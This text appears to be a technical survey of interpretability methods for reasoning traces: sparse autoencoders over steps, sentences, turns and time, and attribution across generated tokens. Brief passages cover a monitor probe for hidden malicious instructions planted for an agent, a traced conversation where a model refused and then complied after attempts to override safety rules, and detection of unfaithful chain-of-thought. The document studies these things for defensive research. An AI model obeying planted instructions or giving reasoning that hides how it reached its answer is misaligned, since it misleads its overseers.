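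A dictionary that averages before applying its threshold can detect the weak signal in the second sentence. A token-level dictionary misses it because it applies the threshold to each token, and averaging its output afterwards doesn't recover the signal. Averaging over longer spans weakens brief activations but preserves lasting ones, so span length partly determines which features the dictionary can learn.

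### Encoding a sentence or a step

A simple way to get one vector per step is to use the vector at the step's last token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, split traces at line breaks and trained a dictionary only on the vectors $h$ at those breaks. They used the usual loss, except that the penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their activity. The method relies on attention having already gathered the important information about the step at the line break. The dictionary has 2,048 features, and they trained it on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to 500 mathematics problems.

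GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. The researchers took the features that were most active on reflection but not on backtracking, and averaged their directions into one vector $w$ of length 1. As the model generated text, they changed its vector at the end of every step:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w\,(w \cdot h)$$

On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the model normally wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps. The average fell to 58.6 with α at −1.5 and rose to 166.9 with α at 1.5. The same vector also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions.

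This intervention changes fewer positions than most steering because it skips the tokens inside each step. But the researchers applied it after the model's final layer, where no later layer or position can use the change, so it can only affect the next token, which is the first word of the next step. The direction may therefore work mainly by making words such as "Wait" more or less likely.

Their experiment with confidence supports the same conclusion. They searched the dictionary for features that make the model's next-token predictions more certain, then steered the model with the best ones. Reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem. "Wait" became less common at the start of steps, and numbers became more common.

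Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, averaged the vectors over each sentence instead. They used dictionaries of only 5 to 50 features because they wanted a short list of the kinds of reasoning a model uses. Small dictionaries are also more reproducible. When they trained a 15-feature dictionary five times from different random starting points, 93.3% of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large dictionaries.

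The researchers then applied the sentence-level dictionary to single tokens. A base model generated text, and a reasoning model trained from it processed the same text. Wherever the two models would have produced different next tokens, the researchers ran the reasoning model's vector through the dictionary, found the most active feature, and steered the base model with a vector trained to produce that kind of reasoning. For reasoning models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering about 5% to 12% of tokens closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the two models. Steering closed only 11% of the gap for those trained on another model's reasoning traces.

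This recovers some of the positional information that averaging discards. However, comparing the two models' predictions also helps determine where to steer, so the 76% doesn't measure how well the dictionary alone locates a reasoning move.

### Separating a step from its context

The vector at the end of a step also contains information from everything before it. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* describes a design that tries to keep only what the step adds. Its encoder is a small language model that reads the context $C_k$ and the finished step $s_k$, and turns its last vector into a sparse list $z_k$. A decoder, also a language model, receives the context and $z_k$ and has to write out the step again. The loss for a step with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ is

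$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(y_i \mid C_k, z_k, y_{<i}) + \lambda \|z_k\|_1$$

The decoder already has the context, so $z_k$ need not encode anything that can be copied from there. For example, if a step reuses a number from the previous step, $z_k$ only has to indicate which number, and the penalty discourages encoding more than that.

To test whether a step's features contain information about the background of the problem, researchers decoded them in the context of an unrelated problem. Three language models rated how independent the decoded text was of the original problem, and the average scores were between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5. The features therefore seem to contain little information about the background.

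The researchers also trained probes to predict properties of a step from its features. The table gives the probes' accuracy in predicting whether the step is correct and whether it follows logically from the context.

| Input to the probe | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, MATH-500 | Logical, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the more common label) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% |
| Token-level features, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% |
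| Token-level features, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% |
| Step-level features, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% |
| Step-level features, Llama-3.2-1B | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% |

Step-level features did better on GSM8K and on logical connection, but token-level features were slightly better at predicting correctness on MATH-500, where the ordinary features of the last token alone reached 86.8%. The probes were small three-layer neural networks, so a high score doesn't mean that any single feature represents correctness.

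The differences were much larger for surface properties. The probes predicted a step's length to within about 2 tokens, while always guessing the average gave an error of 28 to 33 tokens. This accuracy is unsurprising, because the encoder has read the whole step and the decoder has to reproduce it, so the features must contain most of this information.

For the same reason, the results don't support the paper's suggestion that models partly encode whether a step is correct before they write it. Testing that would require a probe on vectors from before the step. The dictionary also learns to reproduce text rather than the vectors of the model that wrote it, so its features describe a step's content given its context and may not correspond to anything that model used.

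Probing for correctness is still useful for voting among sampled answers. Weighting each of 16 votes by its predicted correctness, rather than using ordinary voting, raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 16.6% to 19.4%, but Qwen2.5-0.5B's only from 46.2% to 46.8%.

### Chunks of ordinary text

Steps are easy to find in a trace with clear line breaks, but other text may not divide so neatly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and averaged the vectors in each. They compared two training targets. If μ is the average vector of a chunk and $\hat y(\mu)$ is what the dictionary predicts from it, the losses for neighbouring chunks A and B are, leaving out scaling and a term that revives unused features,

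$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \|\hat y(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat y(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat y(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\right)$$

The first loss trains the dictionary to reconstruct the chunk it receives, including any wording or formatting that remains after averaging. The second trains it to predict the other chunk, which the model has processed separately. A shared topic helps with this prediction, but the exact words of one chunk mostly don't.

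All versions used the same billion training tokens and the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% of those trained to rebuild their own chunk stood for a stable concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary token-level dictionary. Features trained to predict the neighbouring chunk were better at matching passages from the same document that shared few words, ranking the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level dictionary.

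Wang and colleagues also tested how much backtracking features depend on cue words. They looked for a backtracking feature in each dictionary, then rewrote passages to remove the usual verbal cues while keeping the change of plan. The feature from the dictionary trained to rebuild its own chunk still detected 66% of these passages, while the features from both token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. On the original passages, a token-level dictionary did best across the five kinds of reasoning they tested.

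This is good evidence that longer units help a dictionary detect the same reasoning move in different wordings. But the model was only reading these passages, so the test doesn't show that a model uses the feature when it backtracks while solving a problem. A chunk boundary can also fall in the middle of a reasoning step, and a chunk of 512 tokens may contain a dozen steps.

### Whole turns and smaller graphs

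Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average over a whole turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn with the set of positions $T$,

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\bar x - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar x))\|^2$$

The encoder keeps an average of 128 features per turn, whatever the turn's length. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. A feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles is active in the turn-averaged dictionary. The token-level dictionary has features for digits and numerical reasoning, but the researchers found none for the mistake. They chose the example by hand to illustrate the contrast.

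In their larger comparison, a language model judged which list of features better described a turn, and the turn-averaged list won 87.9% of the time. When the judge had to use a list of features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with token-level features and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones, because the token-level features included distinctive details.

One list per turn also makes attribution graphs much smaller. Each node is a feature in a turn instead of a feature at a token, and the edge from feature *A* to feature *B* has the weight

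$$W(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} f_A(t)\,(d_A \cdot g_t)$$

where $g_t$ describes how a small change in the vector at position *t* would affect *B*'s average value over its own turn. For turn-averaged features, $f_A(t)$ is the same at every position. A conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, with four layers, has about 5,000 possible nodes in such a graph, compared with 128,000 in a graph of tokens.

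The researchers used this to study a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused a request, then complied, and finally wrote repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and then to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they instead combined token-level features over each turn, the path led to features for chemical names and a data format. The example is a single graph that they assembled by hand, so it shows what the method can produce but not how often it works.

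Other tests were less favourable to turn-averaged features. The researchers added a feature's direction at every token of a turn and compared the effects with the weights in the graph. The effects matched the weights less closely for turn-averaged features than for token-level ones, and the match got worse as conversations got longer. Error nodes also accounted for more of the computation in turn-averaged graphs.

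Token-level features were also enough to find which part of a long prompt mattered. Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The related paragraph's share of the attribution rose for all eight questions, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points with turn-averaged features and 0.4 to 1.9 with token-level features.

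### Keeping every token but modelling time

A dictionary can also learn lasting features without giving up token positions. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and train them to be similar on neighbouring tokens. The high-level features must reconstruct each vector as well as they can, and all the features together must reconstruct the rest. In a batch of *N* texts, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level features at a token of text *i* and those at the preceding token of text *j*. The added loss is

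$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

plus the same term with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. The numerator rewards similarity to the previous token of the same text. The denominator penalises similarity to tokens from other texts, which keeps the dictionary from making its features constant everywhere. With two texts, for example, similarities of 0.9 to the right neighbour and 0.1 to the wrong one give a loss of 0.37, while 0.5 to both gives 0.69.

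In Gemma 2 2B, the largest jumps between neighbouring tokens, measured relative to the change in the model's own vector, averaged 0.10 for the high-level features. The average was 0.15 for the corresponding group in a similar dictionary trained without this loss. Both dictionaries explained 75% of the variance. But the result may not be stable across training runs. When Luo and colleagues trained a temporal dictionary for the smaller Pythia-160M, its high-level features were less smooth than its low-level ones (0.18 against 0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported the reverse for that model.

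The choice of neighbour also affects what the features represent. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the previous one, the features became better at identifying which text a token came from and worse at identifying its part of speech. The researchers also joined unrelated texts and saw some features stay active after the topic had changed, so an active feature doesn't show that the relevant content is at that position. These features may reflect what the model retains from earlier text.

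Lubana and colleagues' method, Temporal Feature Analysis, doesn't assign features to groups in advance. It splits each vector into a part that earlier vectors can account for, $p_t$, and a new part, $n_t$, which share one dictionary *D*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t - D(p_t + n_t)\|^2 + \lambda R(n_t)$$

An attention layer computes $p_t$ from the earlier vectors, using the current vector to select which ones to combine. A sparse autoencoder then computes $n_t$ from what remains. Only $n_t$ has to be sparse, and the penalty *R* represents this requirement.

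To test the split, the researchers separated the model's activations into slowly and quickly changing halves and measured how similar each part was to each half, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. The new part scored 0.19 with the slow half and 0.75 with the fast half. Ordinary dictionaries scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half, so they mostly capture what changes from token to token. In short stories, the predictable part was more similar between tokens in the same event than between tokens in different events.

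The new part looks useful for finding where a reasoning trace changes direction, since it should stand out when a model drops one approach for another. However, Lubana and colleagues tested stories, ambiguous sentences and dialogues, not reasoning traces. If the preceding text makes a calculation almost inevitable, its result may appear mostly in the predictable part, $p_t$, even though the answer depends on it. Because $p_t$ isn't sparse, it is also harder to describe as a few named features.

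### A timescale for each feature

Luo and colleagues let training decide how long each feature should last. Their encoder first computes an ordinary sparse activation $a_j(t)$ for feature *j*, then updates a running state:

$$h_j(t) = h_j(t-1) + (1 - \lambda_j)\,\big[a_j(t) - h_j(t-1)\big]$$

At each token, each feature's state moves part of the way towards its current activation, and the decoder reconstructs the model's vector from these states. A feature with $\lambda_j$ near 0 follows the current token, and one with $\lambda_j$ near 1 changes slowly. If carrying a feature forward helps reconstruct later vectors, training raises its $\lambda_j$.

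The average activation was 1 in both sentences of the earlier example, but the state of a feature with λ = 0.9 would differ between them. If the feature activates only on the first token, with a value of 20, its state starts at 2 and decays to 0.27 by the twentieth token. If its activation is 1 on every token, the state starts at 0.1 and climbs to 0.88. The state at a single token can still be ambiguous, because 0.27 could come from a strong activation many tokens earlier or a weaker recent one, but the list of activations $a_j(t)$ shows which it was.

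Most features were fast. In Gemma 2 2B, the slowest 1% changed by an average of only 0.03 between neighbouring tokens. The dictionary explained 73% of the variance for this model, as much as the best ordinary dictionary in the comparison. Slow features were harder to describe, however. A language model's explanations scored 0.79 for accuracy on slow features and 0.89 on the fastest half. Slow features were also more often active on punctuation and conjunctions than fast features, which were more often active on nouns. Researchers who look only at the words where a slow feature activates may therefore learn little about what it represents.

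To test whether slow features matter, Luo and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B act as a monitor, reading texts in which an AI agent comes across a hidden malicious instruction. A probe trained on the slow states at the end of the untrusted passage still detected the instruction hundreds of tokens later, and did so better than probes trained on other representations. When the researchers asked Gemma whether the text contained such an instruction, steering with slow features at the last token of the question changed its answer the most. These results concern the monitor's judgement, not the agent's own reasoning.

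Some work also examines reasoning traces. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a temporal dictionary to track how features change during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training on problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for both calculation and multi-step reasoning, while training on easy ones mainly strengthened features for calculating and answering directly. These results don't show where in a trace a feature affects the answer.

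### How much position is worth giving up

Wider units make the graph of a long trace much smaller. With 128 features in each of four layers, an average trace from Bogdan and colleagues' resampling study would have about 2.2 million possible nodes in a graph of tokens and about 74,000 in a graph of sentences. Resampling also scores sentences, so researchers could compare its results directly with a sentence graph.

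A dictionary trained on sentence averages may not work on the individual tokens in a sentence. When Der and colleagues applied their turn-averaged dictionary to single tokens, the squared length of its error was 1.8 times that of the vectors it was meant to reconstruct, so predicting zero would have been more accurate. The error may be smaller for a sentence-averaged dictionary, since sentences are shorter than most turns.

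They also trained a dictionary in which half of the features have to reconstruct the average, and all the features together have to reconstruct the individual tokens. It reconstructed both nearly as well as the specialised dictionaries, and its graphs relied least on error nodes. But its features described turns less completely. Their descriptions won only 31.5% of comparisons, fewer than those of the ordinary token-level features did.

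A feature for a whole step also can't explain why the step began. An encoder that reads a finished step, or averages over it, can produce a "checking" feature only after the model has done the checking. That feature may help explain what comes next, but the cause of the checking must lie in earlier tokens. For backtracking, Ward and colleagues' steering results pointed to the start of the previous sentence. A sentence-level dictionary could at most single out that sentence, which would be precise enough for rewriting it but not for changing a single activation.

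## Following features through a long generated chain

To follow a feature from the start of a reasoning trace to its answer, a researcher would have to connect many attribution graphs, and every token the model writes interrupts the connection. Researchers can use gradients to trace the path from the input to the next-token scores within one run of the model, but gradients cannot pass from one run to the next because the choice of token between them is discrete. If the model chooses "Texas", the next run starts from the same word whether its probability was 51% or 99%, and a small change in the scores usually leaves the text unchanged.

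A feature can affect later tokens through attention as well as by changing which words the model writes. Models store the attention keys and values from each position in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. These keys and values depend on all the text up to that position, so they can contain information that the word there does not.

### An effect that runs through one word

Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model writes three tokens: a state, a colon and a city. A Texas feature is active at the end of the prompt. It makes the model more likely to begin with "Texas", but nothing at later positions uses it. Here are some invented probabilities:

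| | "Texas" as the first token | "Austin" after "Texas:" | "Austin" after "Oklahoma:" | "Austin" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature intact | 90% | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| Feature ablated | 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% |

If a researcher ablates the feature but keeps the written text "Texas:", the probability of "Austin" stays at 95%, and the feature seems irrelevant. If the model rewrites all three tokens with the feature ablated, the probability falls from 86% to 50%, so the feature affects the answer only through the word it caused the model to write.

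In general, let *y* be the text between the feature and the answer, *p*(*y*) the probability that the model writes it, and *m*(*y*) the probability of the answer after it. With *p*′ and *m*′ for the same quantities after ablation, the total effect splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,m(y) - \sum_y p'(y)\,m'(y) = \underbrace{\sum_y \big[p(y) - p'(y)\big]\,m(y)}_{\text{through the words}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p'(y)\,\big[m(y) - m'(y)\big]}_{\text{through stored activations}}$$

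In the example, the words account for 0.4 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.36, the whole effect. If later tokens also used the feature directly, so that ablating it lowered the probability of "Austin" after "Texas:" from 95% to 85%, the stored activations would add 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. For a real trace, the sum covers every text the model might write, so researchers can only estimate it from rollouts.

### What the stored activations carry

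Changing a model's stored activations while keeping its text the same shows how much information is missing from the text. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model writes a block of reasoning and then a short summary. Later tokens can attend to the summary but not to the block. The model computes the summary's keys and values while it can still attend to the block. Recomputing them without the block, with the summary's wording unchanged, lowered performance by 15 percentage points. Part of the drop may have occurred because the new activations were unlike those the model had learned to use.

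*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) locates such information more precisely, though in prompts rather than reasoning traces. The researchers changed one token of a rule, which reversed the correct conclusion about the same data. Transplanting the stored activations of the tokens after the rule carried over the reversed conclusion almost completely, while transplanting those of the changed token had almost no effect. The eight most influential later tokens accounted for 74% to 79% of the effect, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random ones. The model had therefore already worked out the conclusion and stored it at a few later tokens.

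*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tests single tokens of written reasoning by copying the vector at one token into the last position of a prompt that asks for only the answer. A follow-up on two open models, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), reports that such a vector can produce the correct answer even when the reasoning it came from ended in a wrong one. So the text of a trace can be a poor guide to what its activations contain. But these experiments all replace whole vectors or whole sets of keys and values, so they don't identify which features are responsible.

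### One graph per step

A simple way to deal with the breaks is to build a separate graph for each step and leave the graphs unconnected. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* does this with a method called CRV (Circuit-based Reasoning Verification). CRV replaces the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and builds an attribution graph at the last token of every reasoning step. It then reduces each graph to a "structural fingerprint", a list of statistics that includes the number of active features, their average and maximum activation, their distribution across layers, and how densely the graph is connected. A classifier predicts from the fingerprint whether the step is correct.

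They tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems, and discarded every step after the first error in a trace. The scores below give the chance, in percent, that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are incorrect | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
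| Best of ten other methods | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| CRV, trained on the same task | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| CRV, trained on arithmetic only | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| CRV, trained on GSM8K only | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| CRV, trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

CRV beat the other methods, which used output probabilities or the model's ordinary activations, on all three tasks. It transferred poorly between tasks, so the classifier seems to learn signs of error that are specific to each kind of problem. Even its best result, on arithmetic, would be hard to use in practice, because to catch 95% of the errors it has to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 1,000 steps, it would raise about 378 flags, only 11 of them for real errors.

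The model also makes its mistake before the last token of a step. If a step ends in "= 98", the model chose "98" at the position before it, and a graph at the end of the step explains whatever comes next, such as a line break. The researchers also tried graphs at the end of the preceding step, where the model chooses the new step's first token. CRV was worse at predicting errors from these graphs than at recognising completed ones. Its score fell to 68.7 on Boolean expressions and 86.0 on arithmetic, and stayed about the same on GSM8K.

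The fingerprint doesn't record which features were active, so the researchers looked for a cause in the graph of a step that the classifier had flagged. For the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model had correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the sum by 7 too early and got 98. The graph contained a very active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero at that point, the model wrote "Add 7 to the result" and reached the correct answer, 147. In another problem, the model treated a minus sign in front of a bracket as a subtraction from −1. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature just before the error, the model multiplied by −1 instead, which fixed the answer.

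The first of these repairs resembles the Texas example. Because the feature is in the last layer, it acts only on the choice of the next token. Suppressing it made the model write "Add" where it had written "Multiply", and the rest of the solution followed from the new text. This links a named feature to the start of a particular step and to the final answer. However, the paper describes only two repairs and doesn't report how often such attempts failed or whether suppressing another active feature would have worked as well.

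Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, note that CRV is limited to short traces. Their own method aims to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. To save computation, they select a few tokens in each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the sentence and what follows. They build a small graph for each sentence from these tokens, condense it into a vector, and connect the sentences into a larger graph. The edge from sentence *i* to a later sentence *j* is

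$$A_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[j = i+1] + \lambda \max\big(0, \cos(x_i, x_j)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for sentence *i*. The first term is 1 for neighbouring sentences and 0 otherwise, and the second measures similarity. Neither measures influence. Two sentences that repeat the same calculation would have a strong edge even if the later one made no use of the earlier one. The method did better than the alternatives on four datasets of faithful and unfaithful reasoning, but it doesn't trace a cause from one sentence to the next.

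### Passing influence from sentence to sentence

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, connect the steps of a generated chain in a graph whose nodes are tokens or sentences rather than features. Their method, CAGE, starts with any technique that scores how much each earlier unit of text contributed to a later one. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each generated unit add up to 1. These scores form a matrix $A$, with a row for every unit and zeros in the prompt's rows. The total influence over all paths is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$, the same sum that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune their graphs.

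Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes an intermediate step and then an answer. Sentence 1 accounts for 80% of the influence on the step, and sentence 2 for 20%. For the answer, 10% of the influence comes from sentence 1, 30% from sentence 2 and 60% from the step. Sentence 2 therefore has three times as much direct influence on the answer as sentence 1. CAGE adds the influence each sentence has through the step. The total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 for sentence 1 and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 for sentence 2, so sentence 1 has more influence overall.

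Walker and Ewetz tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and checked whether the original sentences received roughly equal shares of the attribution. CAGE did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons. With one scoring technique, the share of sentences in the expected range rose from 26% to 44% for Llama 3 8B. This test favours methods that spread influence evenly, although some sentences may matter more than others. In another test, they deleted the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the paper's main tables, which is stronger evidence that it finds the parts of the prompt that matter.

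CAGE multiplies earlier text's influence on an intermediate sentence by that sentence's influence on the answer, which roughly estimates the part of an effect that passes through the written words. But it doesn't track which information in a sentence later steps use. Suppose the model writes "Tom has 5 apples and Anna has 3", and a later step uses only Tom's number. CAGE would still attribute part of that step to the prompt sentence about Anna. A feature-based method could separate the two numbers, but CAGE doesn't identify features. Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

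Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because signed values cancel and become unstable as they spread through the graph, but this also hides sentences that count against an answer. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the signs. It masks the context, measures how the probability of a fixed response changes, and divides the change among the input tokens. On the attention model in the study, its recall of facts planted in long texts was 6 to 24 percentage points higher than FlashTrace's. FlashTrace follows influence back through generated tokens for a limited number of steps (*Tracing the Evidence*, 2026). Both methods score tokens, so they don't identify which features carried the influence either.

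### Features across generated positions

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, study how the influence of features in the question changes as the answer gets longer. For every feature-position pair in the question, they compute its attribution to each token of the answer, again by multiplying activation and gradient. In Qwen3-4B, the total size of these attributions was largest for the first one or two generated tokens, then declined gradually, and was still more than half its peak at position 31.

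The most influential features changed faster than the total. The top 100 features of two tokens in the same answer overlapped more than those of tokens from different answers to the same question, but only when the two tokens were within about ten positions of each other. A list of features that explains the start of an answer may therefore be of little use for explaining its tenth or twentieth word.

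Cho and colleagues then added the model's earlier output tokens as possible sources. The question accounted for more of the attribution at first, but the generated text drew level at around position 25 and accounted for about 55% by position 30. Part of this shift is due to length. One of the questions in the study has only ten words, so by position 30 most of the text is the model's own. In a long reasoning trace, this would be true at almost any token.

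All of these scores hold the text fixed. If a feature in the question determined the first word of the answer, and that word determined the rest, the scores would count only the feature's effect on the first word. The early peak therefore shows where the question's features act directly, and may understate their influence on the rest of the answer.

The researchers also ran a small test on reasoning traces. They had Qwen3-0.6B solve problems from GSM8K and MATH-500 in up to 12 steps, sampled 64 versions of each step, and grouped the versions by meaning and by the features behind them. For every pair of steps, they steered with the five features from the earlier step most associated with a group of versions of the later step, and checked whether that group's scores rose and fell with steering strength.

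| Earlier step | Later step | Correlation between steering strength and score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.17 |
| All pairs | | 0.13 |

The first step had a consistent influence even on distant steps. When the earlier step was the third or later, the correlations were all between −0.17 and 0.16, so the selected features mostly did not have the predicted effect. This is one of the few experiments that connect features of one reasoning step to the content of another. But a correlation measures only how consistently the scores moved in the predicted direction, not how far, and the model is very small. The test also scored versions the model had already written, so it doesn't show whether steering would have changed the trace or its answer. Cho and colleagues leave fully tracing influence from token to token to future work.

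### Whether the model's own output counts as a cause

Anyone tracing features through generated text has to treat the words the model has already written either as causes or as part of the result. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, shows how this choice can change the answer. If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict that an adjective such as "noir" comes next. But someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from would expect the answer to be "black".

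Nguyen measured attribution in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token, as it answered 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each. When all the preceding text could receive attribution, the generated tokens got 29%, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed and gave attribution only to the prompt, which also changed how the prompt tokens ranked. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared just over half of their top five tokens.

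The exact percentages are uncertain. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, whose attributions should add up to the change in the model's output. On this model, the sum was typically off by between 47% and 121% of that change, depending on the settings. The ranking was more reliable. For 91% of the outputs, deleting the top-ranked tokens first did more damage than deleting tokens in random order.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that the prompt didn't matter because most of the attribution goes to the generated text. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and most of the attribution goes to the preceding words of the summary. Those words helped the model predict the next word, but a passage in the source document may have led the model to write them.

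Holding the generated text fixed misses that influence because it measures only what the prompt adds once the earlier words are in place. In the Texas example, counting the written words as causes attributes "Austin" to the word "Texas", while holding them fixed attributes none of it to the Texas feature. The effect of 0.36 appears only when the analysis also traces what led the model to write "Texas". The right method depends on what the researcher wants to change. Knowing that the word mattered is enough to correct the answer by editing the trace, but a researcher who wants to stop the model from writing a faulty step needs to know which features produced it.

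### How far each method gets

| Method | What receives a score | Does it identify features? | Does it follow influence through written words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | Each step, from a graph at its last token | Only when researchers go back to the graph | No |
| CAGE | Sentences or tokens | No | Yes, as shares that add up to 1 |
| Cho and colleagues | Features at positions, for each later token or step | Yes | No |
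| Nguyen | Tokens | No | No |

CAGE can connect distant steps but doesn't identify what connects them. Cho and colleagues identify features, though they trace only the direct effects. CRV's repairs come closest to following an identified feature through later steps, because the researchers changed a named feature and let the model write the rest of the solution. They did this for only two hand-picked errors in short arithmetic problems.

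Researchers could measure a feature's effect on the answer in two stages, first how much the feature changes the probability of a word, then how much that word changes the answer. In the Texas example, these are 0.4 and 0.9, so the full effect is their product, 0.36. Multiplying them is enough because the model has only two words to choose from and doesn't use the feature again. In a real trace, the model could express the same step in many ways, and the feature could also affect the answer through stored activations, whichever word the model wrote.

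## Finding the decisive position first, then what acts there

A researcher can first find the sentence of a trace that changed the answer, then look only for components that act there. This avoids testing every feature at every position. The fullest example so far uses this method with attention heads instead of features.

### Decisions that take a single token

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studies the open reasoning model Qwen3-14B assigning diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt lists all 5,651 possible codes, and the model reasons in writing about which ones apply. It writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so every choice between codes is a choice of one token. The first letter selects a chapter, which is a broad clinical area, and the later characters select a code within it. The code format therefore shows where each decision occurs,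 so Saha Roy could skip the compute-intensive search for these positions.

The 100 traces contain 2,064 first letters to test. At each one, the output is the model's preference for the letter it wrote over all the other possible letters. If $z_y$ is the logit of the written letter and $C$ is the set of competitors,

$$m = z_y - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c}$$

For example, a logit of 10 for the written letter and 4 for each of two competitors gives a preference of about 5.3, or odds of roughly 200 to 1.

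Saha Roy then used a gradient estimate to select about 40 of the model's 1,600 heads at each position, ablated these one at a time by replacing the head's output at that position with its average over the whole text, and measured how much the preference fell.

### Measuring where nothing is decided

Such a ranking always puts some head first, even if no head affects the decision. Saha Roy therefore ran the same procedure at 20 positions per trace in ordinary prose, away from any code, with a random letter in place of the chosen one. The model makes no decision about codes at these positions, but 309 heads still had a significant positive effect and 282 had a significant negative one. Some heads apparently change the scores of letters wherever they are active. To correct for this, Saha Roy subtracted each head's average effect at the prose positions from its average effect at the real decisions.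 As a check, Saha Roy used half of the prose positions as a baseline for the other half, and no head passed the test.

The correction may not remove every general effect. A head that sharpens whatever preference the model already has would make the chosen letter more likely at a real decision and a random letter less likely elsewhere. Subtracting that negative effect would raise the head's score instead of lowering it.

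A transplant test helps with this problem. Saha Roy took a position in another patient's text where the model had chosen a different chapter, inserted the outputs of a set of heads from the original text, and measured how much of the original preference came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{set}} - m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose the preference for N is −9 in the other patient's text, rises to 6 when the outputs of all heads are inserted, and rises to 1 when only those of eight heads are inserted. The eight heads then recover 10/15, or 0.67, of the full change. A head that only sharpens existing preferences would not produce this shift, because its output contains no information about which chapter to choose.

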